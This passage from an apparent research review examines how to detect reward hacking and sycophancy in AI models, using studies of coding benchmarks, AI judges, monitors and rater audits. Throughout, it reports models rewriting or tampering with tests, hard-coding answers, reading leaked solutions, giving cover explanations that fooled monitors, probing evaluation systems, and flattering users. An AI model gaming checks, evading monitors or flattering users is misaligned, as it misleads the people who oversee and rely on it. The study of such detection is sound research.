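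The auditor needs to know how often the check accepts exploits that the reward source also accepts. To test this directly, the auditor can take outputs known to be wrong, split them by whether the reward source accepted them, and compare how often the check accepts each group. If the check accepts a much larger share of the outputs that the reward source accepted, the two share failure modes.

This test needs gold labels for a sample, or deliberately planted exploits. The sample should include outputs from the model in training, not only from its starting version. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

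Without such a sample, the auditor has to rely on how people built the check. It helps if the check uses information that the reward source lacks. For example, the answer key to Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from people who had read the whole passage, which the reward model never received. A judge given only what the reward source had can examine it more carefully, but has no new information to check the answer against.

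A check also needs a different author from the reward, or the same misunderstanding of the task can end up in both. The shared rubric in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had this effect. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2, the newer version of a benchmark, because some of its gold labels came from a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude, and he was testing judges from the same model families.

A judge may also share errors with the model under test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider.

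The model must not be able to influence the check, which is hard to guarantee for any judge that reads the model's text. The trained Llama used an invented policy and self-praise to sway the judge. One remedy is to limit what the check receives. The oracle in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment received only a list of the features that an explanation cited, so praise could not have changed its score. The problem is worse when the model can alter the check itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a small model that could overwrite its evaluator and ended up exploiting this in 99.9% of attempts, while solving 1.2% of the problems.

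The table applies these questions to four checks from the studies.

| Check | Information the reward source lacked | How the model could influence it | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests in SpecBench | Combinations of features | Only through the program it submits | None |
| Answer key to the reading questions | The passage, read without a time limit | It could not | None in the main runs |
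| Liu and colleagues' gold judge | None | Through the text of its answers | Supplied scores and reasoning for the training judges |
| Mahmoud and colleagues' panel | None, when it used the rubric | Through the text of its answers | Helped to select the training judges |

A check also loses its independence if a developer trains on its verdicts, and using it to select a model has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model, all with a true score of 70%, and keeps the one that does best on a check whose random error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the winner will score about 73.7%, and the extra 3.7 points are luck. If some versions have learned to exploit the check, selection will favour those. The developer therefore needs to measure the chosen model with a second check that played no part in the choice.

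## When does a failed check show an exploit and not an honest mistake?

An independent check can show that a program earned reward it did not deserve, but not why. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models learn to cheat on tests, compares wrong programs that passed every test the model could see. In one task, the visible tests expected 6 for the list [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9]. The program checked for those two lists, returned the expected numbers, and returned 0 for anything else. Another program, which had to add up how long a series of poisonings lasted, used a real method but mishandled overlaps, and the visible tests happened not to expose the mistake.

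A program with an honest mistake and one with stored answers could both fail hidden tests, but only the second is an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues therefore do not treat a hidden-test failure alone as evidence of reward hacking. Raters also accept honest errors. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, evaluators approved more than 40% of the model's wrong answers even before it was trained with RLHF.

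### How many failures are exploits?

Honest mistakes can outnumber exploits among the failures. Suppose 1,000 programs pass the visible tests and 5% of them are exploits. If the held-out tests catch 90% of the exploits but also reject 10% of the honest programs, then 45 exploits and 95 honest programs fail.

| | Fail held-out tests | Pass held-out tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 45 | 5 | 50 |
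| Honest programs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 failures (about 32%) are exploits, so an auditor who called every failure an exploit would be wrong roughly two-thirds of the time. The check is still useful, because a failure raises the chance of an exploit from 5% to 32% and a pass lowers it to 0.6%.

A failed check is stronger evidence of an exploit when honest programs rarely fail. If 2% of honest programs fail, exploits make up 70% of the failures, but if 30% fail, exploits make up only 14%. Honest programs probably fail more often on larger tasks, which have more parts to get wrong, so a failure there is weaker evidence of an exploit. Large tasks are also where SpecBench found its widest gaps.

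Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 145 problems whose tests matched their descriptions. Only nine of the resulting programs passed the visible tests and failed at least one held-out test, so the figures are very small. The researchers judged that four of the nine were honest attempts, two had stored answers to the tests, and three used heuristics, such as working out small cases properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Clear exploits therefore made up two of the nine failures, or five if heuristics count.

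The number of held-out tests a program fails can help distinguish an exploit from an honest mistake. Each of the honest programs failed only one, because it was too slow or missed an unusual case, whereas a program that is only a table of stored answers should fail nearly all of the tests. But agents often mix real code with stored answers, so failing only a few tests does not rule out an exploit.

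### Does the model's understanding matter?

People who agree about why a program failed may still disagree about whether to call the failure cheating. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines cheating broadly. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, define it as exploiting a gap between what an evaluation is supposed to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST's *Background* to their work adds that a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule. CAISI's definition also applies whether or not the model understood, or should have understood, that its solution was unwanted.

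This makes sense for an evaluator, because the score is misleading whatever the model understood. One of CAISI's benchmarks asks models to break into a server through a particular vulnerability. In at least 4.8% of the logs, a model succeeded by flooding the server until it crashed. The model may have thought that a crash counted as success, but the score still doesn't show whether the model could exploit the vulnerability.

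CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three AI reviewers read the record of each attempt alongside the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. They rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and separately flag any cheating that led directly to success. Unlike a held-out test, the intended solution provides a kind of ground truth about the method.

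A narrower definition counts only shortcuts that the model could have known were unwanted. This suits someone who wants to predict how the model will behave elsewhere, because a misunderstanding and a deliberate shortcut need different remedies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* takes a position between the two. Its definition requires an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, but not an intention to deceive.

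The narrower definition is hard to apply because it requires establishing what the model understood. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some of them may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. How such cases are treated can change an evaluation's result. METR, which estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts (METR, 2026).

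Zhao and colleagues concluded from weaker models' larger gaps that these models hack more. That follows if any unearned score counts as hacking, but on the narrower definition it follows only if the models could have known they were taking a shortcut. A model that writes working code for joining and for grouping, but can't get the two to work together, may have reached the limit of its ability. Zhao and colleagues partly explain the trend this way, saying that stronger models are better at working out the design that the tests imply.

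Some of these gaps can still count as exploits under the narrower definition. The task descriptions said that users would combine the features, so an agent could have tested combinations itself. But an agent can know what the user wants without knowing that its program fails to do it, and the gap alone can't show that the agent knew about the failure.

The definition of a reward exploit used so far avoids some of this difficulty because it requires only that a fault in the reward reinforced the behaviour. Comparing the model with a copy trained on a sound reward, as Helff and colleagues did, can show whether that happened, regardless of what either copy understood.

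### Tasks that leave no room for honest mistakes

Some researchers avoid the base-rate problem by designing tasks in which an honest mistake can't earn the reward. Countdown-Code, for example, is based on a number game in which the model might have to reach 57 using 6, 83, 96 and 10 once each with ordinary arithmetic. The model receives one file with the numbers and a space for its answer, and another with the test. It can edit both. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle.

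The test is sound as long as nobody changes it or the puzzle, so an honest arithmetic mistake fails and earns nothing. The model has to tamper with a file to get a reward for a wrong answer. One model rewrote the test to accept anything. Another failed to reach 57, found that it could reach 175, and changed the target to 175. In the calculation above, the 95 honest failures disappear and every rewarded wrong answer is an exploit.

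Khalifa and colleagues could therefore measure the exploit rate exactly during training. Only two of the eight models they trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat. They then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated, and followed this with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, now cheated in 96.3% of its answers.

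This precision is possible only when the test's sole flaw is that the model can tamper with it. On ordinary programming problems, programs with honest mistakes could again pass the visible tests, so Khalifa and colleagues had to ask another model, GPT-5-nano, whether each program contained copied test values or fixed answers. Its agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

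*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes honest success impossible by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. In one task, a correct function returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. In another version of the benchmark, the tests contradict each other. The instructions told agents to follow the description, stop if they found a faulty test, and not modify the tests. A program that passes has almost certainly violated the description.

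The "almost" is needed because a language model altered the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original solution or an empty patch passed. They could not do this for the short problems, which had no standard solutions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the short problems with one altered test. One of its methods was to write a value that compared as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests both passed. More capable models generally cheated more, the reverse of the trend in SpecBench. Both trends could be real if weaker models more often fail to do what the user asked and stronger ones are better at getting past a test they can't pass honestly. However, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, and AISI found no clear relation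 between cheating and capability in its own tests.

On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose instruction to 1% under the strictest. The loosest instruction told models to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that chose the tests violated the description but still obeyed one of two conflicting instructions. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% when agents could stop and ask for human help. This suggests that it could often recognise the problem, which is relevant to whether it could have known that passing was unwanted.

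Because nearly every pass is a violation, ImpossibleBench can also measure how well AI monitors detect cheating. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems. On the multi-file SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet caught 42–50% and Opus 57–65%.

One case the monitors missed involved a database setting with an old name and a new one. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote code that correctly preferred the new name. When the altered test failed, it switched to the old name and said this was for backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the explanation. The researchers could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task, but they knew the monitor was wrong because they had made the task impossible.

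These rates describe what models do when they can't succeed honestly, so they don't measure how often models cheat on tasks they could solve. When a configuration error made one of AISI's cybersecurity tasks impossible, the model went as far as running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, but it did not succeed.

### Planted loopholes

Planted loopholes keep the task solvable but leave a record when a model uses them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added a simulated file system to 21 text games. In some games the file system contained a hidden file with the answer, and in others it exposed a bug in the game's code. Each run consisted of three games. Across 12 models, the software flagged the use of hidden answers in an average of 12.7% of runs and the use of bugs in 34.8%.

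A flag proves what the model did, but not always why. The bug in Tower of Hanoi, for example, let a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. A model could make that move to cheat or because it had lost track of the rules. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models may trigger bugs by accident and that a model may open a file out of curiosity. They consider deliberate cheating more likely because models that had cheated once almost always did so again, and some acknowledged the rules in their reasoning before breaking them. This is reasonable evidence that models used hidden answers deliberately, since that is where the repetition was measured, but it doesn't establish how much of the higher rate for bugs is accidental.

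A follow-up, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put the solution and tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder that the agent could open, and varied how much the agent knew about what was off limits. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and a hint about leaked information reduced it to 5.7%. When the instructions prohibited reading solutions or tests, the agent never opened them.

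The model's rate is 34.5% if every violation of the designer's intent counts, but one of the lower figures if the model must have known that the shortcut was unwanted. According to the paper, a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the quoted text only explains what the files are for. Claude Opus 5, which had received no warning, opened a test file, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without the file. It is hard to call that concealment, though the score would still mislead an evaluator who did not read the report. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the solution anyway, reasoning that the instructions did not forbid running it.

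The paper calls its rates lower bounds because planted loopholes can't reveal exploits that their designers did not foresee. The rates are lower bounds only if every access to the planted files is a hack.

How often a model exploits one known loophole may not predict how often it exploits another. The same researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two other benchmarks, and all four cheated on 78–100% of ImpossibleBench's tasks but on at most 2% of EvilGenie's. Of the four, GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A low rate on planted loopholes therefore doesn't guarantee that a model won't exploit an unforeseen one.

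Held-out tests can catch an exploit that nobody anticipated, provided it makes the program fail, but they can't distinguish it from an honest bug. An auditor can use them to find suspicious programs and then inspect the code and the record of the agent's actions.

### Separating persuasion from honest error

The same ambiguity arises when people rate answers. If they approve a wrong answer, the model may have learned to persuade them, or it may have made an honest mistake that they missed. ImpossibleBench leaves sycophancy, in which a model says what people want to hear, to future work. Researchers could adapt its design by offering a model several answers that are all wrong, telling it to say so if none is right, and having people judge its replies. Raters would be wrong to approve any of the offered answers.

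The model would also need enough information to recognise the error. A coding agent can detect that a test contradicts the description, but a model that argues for a wrong answer may be making an honest mistake. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot had enough information to recognise its errors, but the model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment usually had to guess. Its wrong choices could have been honest mistakes, but inventing quotations to support them was dishonest.

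Researchers could also plant a weakness in the rater. They might tell the model that raters will check only one half of a report, specify which half, and vary it between reports. Honest mistakes should be about equally common in a given half whether or not raters check it. If training on the raters' approval makes false claims more common only in the unchecked half, the model has learned to exploit the weakness. As with planted files, this test would cover only the weakness the researchers chose.

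One can also compare how often raters accept the model's right and wrong answers before and after training. Clearer writing should raise acceptance of both. If acceptance rises only for wrong answers, training has made the raters worse at telling them apart.

Wen and colleagues did not plant errors, but their published figures allow a version of this comparison. Approval is the share of answers that are wrong and accepted (W) plus the share that are right and accepted (V). The raters' error rate is W plus the share that are right and rejected. If A is approval, E is the error rate and C is the share of right answers, then

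W = (A + E − C) / 2 and V = (A − E + C) / 2.

For the model trained with the general reward model, A rose by 9.4 points, E rose by 7.4 and C fell by 1.8, so W rose by 9.3 points and V by only 0.1. The other two rows assume that correctness did not change, which is approximately true.

| Experiment | Change in approval | From wrong answers (W) | From right answers (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
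| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | −0.1 |

In all three experiments, essentially all of the increase in approval came from wrong answers. A general improvement in clarity doesn't easily explain this, because it should have raised approval of right answers too. The pattern is also consistent with the control runs on right answers. The calculation assumes that the approval and error figures come from the same verdicts, and differences of a few points could be chance. It also doesn't show whether the missing passages caused the change in the reading experiments, or whether any of the models could have detected that their answers were wrong.

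## Can an exploit be recognised without any ground truth?

Someone who finds that an agent has deleted a failing test can tell that something is wrong without held-out tests. Liu and colleagues discovered the fabricated refusals by reading the answers, even though these refusals had fooled their second check, a gold judge. If many exploits are this plain, independent ground truth matters less than the previous sections suggest, because an observer could recognise an exploit from the output or from the record of the agent's work.

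### Reading the code

EvilGenie, the benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, directly compares reading a program with running held-out tests as ways to detect exploits. It has 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The agent works in a folder that contains the visible tests, their answers and the script that runs them, all of which it can edit. The researchers looked for exploits using held-out tests, a check for changes to the test files, and AI judges that read the problem and the final program. People then reviewed the submissions that any of these methods flagged.

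The judges did very well on the 145 problems whose tests matched their descriptions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes on the programs that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code submitted for these problems. GPT-5 caught every exploit but wrongly flagged one legitimate program that had an adjustable setting. The file check flagged only the Gemini runs described earlier.

The held-out tests caught no exploit that GPT-5 had missed, and they failed four honest programs. They also passed three of Claude's programs that used heuristics and did not solve the problem in general, because the heuristics happened to work on the test inputs. A reader could see the shortcut in the code. When the researchers later compared a wider range of models, they dropped the held-out tests and relied on GPT-5 as the judge.

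This supports the objection, but the evidence is thin. Gabor and colleagues count 12 exploits among the 308 programs from Codex and Claude, although their breakdown by agent adds up to 11. Only four of those were on the 145 clear problems, so a perfect score there means finding four exploits. The held-out tests were also a weak baseline, because they were a random sample of the same test suite and shared its gaps, unlike the hidden tests written for SpecBench.

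The human review has a similar limit. People reviewed 27 problems and spot-checked some of the rest, so they could have missed an exploit that passed the tests and fooled every judge. The reviewers also relied on reading, so their verdicts are not a fully independent standard for judges that do the same.

The other nine problems were ambiguous because their tests either accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the description. Each agent exploited the tests on two to four of these nine problems, compared with one to three of the 145 clear ones. Some of the ambiguous problems were nearly impossible to pass honestly.

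The judges also did worse on the ambiguous problems, where each missed two or three exploits. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judges never saw the tests, so a program written to satisfy the incorrect one looked like an honest mistake. A reader would have needed to see the test as well as the program to recognise the exploit.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected far more examples in *HACKTRACE*. They recorded 173,561 attempts at contest problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had GPT-5.4 look for shortcuts such as altered tests and stored answers, whether or not the shortcut worked. In a blind audit of 305 attempts, human reviewers with AI assistance agreed with the labels 97% of the time. In 150 cases the program contained a shortcut but passed the hidden tests, so an auditor with only those tests would have missed the shortcut.

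The study also shows why test results can be the wrong evidence for recognising an attempt to cheat. Jiang and colleagues trained monitors to detect shortcuts, some on all attempts and some only on those that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. They measured how often a monitor ranked a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem, where chance is 0.5. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained on all attempts scored between 0.96 and 0.998, while those trained only on successful exploits scored between 0.13 and 0.65. However, GPT-5.4 labelled the shortcuts with access to the results of running the code, so the experiment did not test reading without any information about the outcome.

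### Following a training run

An exploit of an AI judge leaves no deleted test behind. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether an auditor could still recognise one by examining the outputs of a training run. They gave the judge a known weakness by setting the training reward to

R = (ordinary judge's score) + 0.5 × b,

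where b is 1 if the answer contains a feature they chose to favour and 0 otherwise. The favoured feature was a set of words, a friendly tone, a fixed format or praise for the answer itself.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four weaknesses on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the weakness, and the training reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score fell or levelled off. They dated the start of each exploit by when the two scores separated and the favoured feature became common among high-scoring answers.

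An auditing agent built on the language model Qwen3.5-plus then had to find the exploits. It could see the outputs, the prompts, the rubrics, and the training step and total reward of each answer, but not the ordinary score and the bonus separately. It could also write programs to analyse this data. The agent raised an alert in all six runs, and its estimates of when the exploit began were off by 20 steps on average.

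| Favoured feature and task | Exploit began at step | Agent's estimate | Agent's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | Commentary about the answer |
| Words, instructions | 116 | 132 | Wordiness and overuse of "empower" |
| Words, medicine | 91 | 86 | Longer answers |
| Friendly tone, medicine | 68 | 75 | Padding with commentary |
| Format, instructions | 301 | 383 | A fixed template |
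| Self-praise, medicine | 460 | 454 | Self-praise |

Comparing answers from different stages of training was important for spotting exploits. Two simpler monitors read three answers from each of 16 training steps and judged each step separately. Each missed three of the six exploits, even though one was also given the rewards. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" is unremarkable alone, but the phrase becomes suspicious if it spreads through the answers as training continues.

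The agent was better at detecting a change than at explaining it. In the medical run that favoured particular words, it attributed the change to the length of the answers, even though it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence. A developer who relied on that explanation might have penalised long answers and left the actual weakness in place.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on the six runs that contained an exploit, so its false alarm rate is unknown. A detector that always raised an alert would also have found all six, though it could not have dated them. The planted weaknesses rewarded features that are visible in the text, and the researchers warn that subtler exploits may need outside evaluation or human review to detect.

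The agent's evidence also could not fully establish an exploit. It could show that a habit had spread and that answers with it scored well, but good habits spread in the same way. For example, inviting further questions might improve a medical answer. Wang and colleagues knew that the planted habits were not improvements because they could see the ordinary judge's score, which differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. They also tested the trained models on separate benchmarks. On HealthBench, the model that had learned to praise its own medical answers scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the planted weakness. The auditing agent had neither the judge's score nor the benchmark results, so its alert was a reason to investigate, much like the warning from Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap.

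### Changing only the user's opinion

Sycophancy is easier to test without an answer key. The tester asks a model the same question more than once and changes only the opinion the user expresses. This is called a counterfactual test because it shows what the model would have answered if the user had expressed a different opinion. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) states that agreement is not sycophantic if the model would have given the same answer without the user's opinion.

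Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned this into a score. They added opposite hints to each question, such as "I think maybe it's A" and "I think it's not A", without adding any evidence. The score is

S = log₁₀[(p₊ + τ) / (p₋ + τ)],

where p₊ is how often the model chooses A when the hint favours it, p₋ is how often it chooses A when the hint opposes it, and τ is 0.000001, which prevents division by zero. If the model chooses A 60% of the time with the favourable hint and 30% with the opposing one, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A score of zero means that the direction of the hint made no overall difference.

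They tested six models on 500 questions of each of three kinds, none with an agreed right answer. For posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, the average score ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's score means it condemned the poster roughly 3.3 times as often when the hint pointed that way. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly below zero, so it tended to move away from the user's view.

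Very high scores need care because averages that include them can exaggerate differences between models. When Mistral had to choose the better of two answers, one forceful hint produced a score of 5.97. The model chose A about 93% of the time with the favourable hint and never with the opposing one. If it had chosen A just 1% of the time with the opposing hint, the score would have been 1.97.

If a question has two options and exactly one is right, a model that changes its answer between two versions that differ only in the user's stated opinion must be wrong once. A tester who finds that 40% of pairs change therefore knows that at least 20% of all the answers are wrong. The test shows that the user's opinion had undue influence, but the tester can't tell from it which answer in a pair is right. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times will also pass the test.

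Moral questions are less clear-cut. One measure in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents a dispute from each side and counts the model as sycophantic if it absolves both people. Absolving both is often a good sign of flattery, but sometimes neither person is at fault. Another measure in the paper does require an answer key, because it counts how often a model abandons a right answer when the user objects.

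A model can also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that most sycophancy benchmarks use a single fixed template, although formatting changes that preserve meaning have shifted models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A fair test should therefore measure how often the model changes its answer when the question is reworded but the user's opinion stays the same.

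Even when a user's opinion does change a model's answer, the cause need not be a desire for approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added false claims to factual questions and varied the claims' stated source. The four models they tested, from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families, followed a claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and most often when it came from an apparently reliable source. It made little difference whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would.

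In a further comparison that also included true claims, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus therefore looks less sycophantic partly because it is less willing to change its answer at all. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy arises when a model gives an unsupported claim too much weight as evidence.

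A counterfactual test can reveal this mistake whatever its cause, but it can't show that training on approval produced it. To show that, a tester would need to run the test on the same model before and after training. If the effect of the user's opinion grew, but did not grow in a copy trained on a sound reward, the tester would have good evidence of an exploit without needing an answer key.

### The GPT-4o update

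In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout because the updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard evaluations had generally looked good before release. A trial with a small number of users had also gone well, judging by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

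Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the updated GPT‑4o said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases didn't measure sycophancy either. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

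This case supports the objection, since people without an answer key noticed a problem that did not show up in the measurements. It also illustrates the danger of a check that resembles the reward. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a source of reward, and the user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well in it. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

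It is hard to tell how much weight the testers' doubts deserved, because OpenAI wrote its account after the failure and did not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they often did, blocking every such release would stop many good ones. A counterfactual test would have been more specific and would not have needed an answer key either. Such tests were already available, as Bhalla and Gligorić trace them back to 2023. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block releases based on testers' judgements even when the measurements looked good.

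### Is reading itself an independent check?

A defender of the ground-truth view can reply that the reader supplies the independent check. Anyone who recognises the lookup table in SpecBench as a fake knows that a compiler has to work on new programs, and this knowledge does not come from the visible tests. EvilGenie gives this reply some support, because whether the exploits were recognised depended on how capable the reader was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 read the same programs, but on the clear problems GPT-3.5 missed all four exploits and GPT-4.1 found them all.

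But if every successful reading counts as ground truth, the claim that legibility depends on ground truth can never be wrong. The narrower definition used so far requires evidence of whether an output succeeded. Reading only sometimes provides that evidence, as when a reader works out the right answer or finds an input on which the program must fail. Seeing that an agent deleted a test doesn't provide it, because the program may still be correct, as Gemini's were. The reader recognises that exploit by knowing a rule about how the agent was supposed to earn its score.

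Counterfactual tests also rely on the rule that an unsupported opinion should not decide the answer. The objection is therefore right about exploits that break a known rule, since an observer can recognise them without knowing whether the result is correct. But when the exploit consists of a wrong result, the reply is right that the observer has to know or find out something about the right answer, and the judgement is only as reliable as that knowledge.

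### Where reading fails

Exploits in long records are hard to recognise, even for capable AI models. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested AI models on 517 records of coding sessions, 268 of which contained an exploit. The records averaged about 26 messages. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, with instructions to make the exploits subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged each record alone. F1 penalises both missed exploits and false alarms, and random guessing on a set this evenly divided would score about 50%.

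GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it could compare several records, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that exploits are easier to recognise when compared with other outputs. The models had more trouble with exploits that required understanding the code's purpose than with those visible in its form. In some records the user accepts the agent's shortcut, which Deshpande and colleagues warn could mislead a reader. The sessions are invented and the models date from January 2026, so the scores may not apply to newer models or to ordinary work. ImpossibleBench reports a similar result, though, as its monitors caught much less cheating in tasks with many files.

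Specialist judgements cause a different problem, because two readers can see the same evidence and apply different standards. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 decide whether agents had used them. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs overall. They agreed least on tasks where they had to decide how much of an apparent result was noise, because they set different thresholds for noise.

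The researchers also compared the judges with people on 25 deliberately difficult cases. Each judge matched the human verdict on 19. The two judges agreed on 23, but in 5 of those their shared verdict differed from the human one. These figures are weak evidence of the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs, but they show that agreement between two judges on a hard case doesn't establish that their verdict is right.

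Some claims can't be checked just by reading them. Every feature cited in the padded explanations from Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment was real, so a reader could have identified the padding only by working out how the policy would decide other requests.

Reading an output is least reliable when training has optimised it to convince a similar reader, as Wen and colleagues' warning about spot-checks implies. A reader who starts out independent can also become unreliable. Jiang and colleagues note that a model may learn to evade a monitor that reads only visible text once the monitor's verdicts affect the model's reward.

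## What can replace ground truth where raters' approval is the only signal?

People often rate outputs for which nobody has an answer key, and the key can be missing for different reasons. A lawyer could find the mistake in a draft contract if somebody paid for the time. Nobody can score a forecast about next year until next year. Two readers who disagree about a poem may share no standard that would settle it. The claim that a model persuaded its raters means something different in each case.

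| Why there is no answer key | Example | What persuasion would mean | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth is costly | A summary of a patient's treatment options | Raters approve more answers that a specialist with enough time would reject | Expert review of a random sample |
| The truth arrives late | A forecast, or advice about changing jobs | Approval rises but results do not improve | Comparison with later outcomes |
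| People do not agree that there is one | An argument about whether a tax is fair | Disputed | A measure of influence, or people's considered judgement |

### Auditing a random sample

Specialists can't review every output in a training run, but they can review enough to estimate how often raters approve bad ones. An auditor picks approved outputs at random and gives them to specialists who have no time limit and don't know the raters' verdicts.

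Suppose raters approved 8,000 of 10,000 medical answers. Specialists review 200 of the approved answers and find 30 wrong, or 15%. The 95% interval is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.05,

so somewhere between 800 and 1,600 of the approved answers are probably wrong. The width of the interval depends on how many answers the specialists review and hardly at all on how many there are. The same 200 reviews would say almost as much about eight million answers.

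To find out whether training made things worse, the auditor also needs a sample of the model's answers from before training, on the same kind of prompts. Small audits can detect only large changes. If 8% of approved answers were wrong before training and 15% afterwards, reviewing 200 from each version measures that 7-point difference with a margin of error of about 6 points. With 50 from each, the margin is about 12 points, and the auditor can't tell the change from chance.

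An increase would not prove persuasion either, because the share also rises if the model makes more mistakes. The false positive rate avoids this problem, but measuring it also requires a sample of rejected answers. If specialists review 100 of the 2,000 rejected answers and find 60 wrong, about 1,200 of the rejected answers are wrong. About 1,200 of the approved answers are also wrong, so the raters accepted about half of the wrong answers.

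Audits are poor at detecting rare, serious errors. Finding no errors in 200 answers is still consistent with a true error rate of about 1.5%. A larger sample also doesn't correct the specialists' own mistakes. If they catch every bad answer but also reject 5% of good ones, a measured error rate of 15% corresponds to a true rate of about 10.5%.

The audit labels have to stay out of training. Once specialists' verdicts affect the reward, training pushes the model to win the specialists' approval. A falling error rate could then mean that the model makes fewer errors or that it has learned to persuade specialists, and the audit wouldn't show which. A developer who wants to train on specialist verdicts should buy a separate set of labels, because an audit needs random cases, while training may gain most from cases where the reward is most misleading.

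### A little verification during training

The evidence for that last point comes from mathematics, where some developers reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Accuracy can then collapse while the reward rises. In two studies, researchers tried to prevent such failures with a limited amount of outside checking.

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight answers to each problem. Their system took the most common answer, translated it and the problem into Lean, and searched for a proof. If it found one, only answers that matched the proven one earned a reward. If it found none, the most common answer received a small penalty, and the other answers earned more or less depending on how many of them agreed. This let training continue without rewarding a majority answer that had not been proven.

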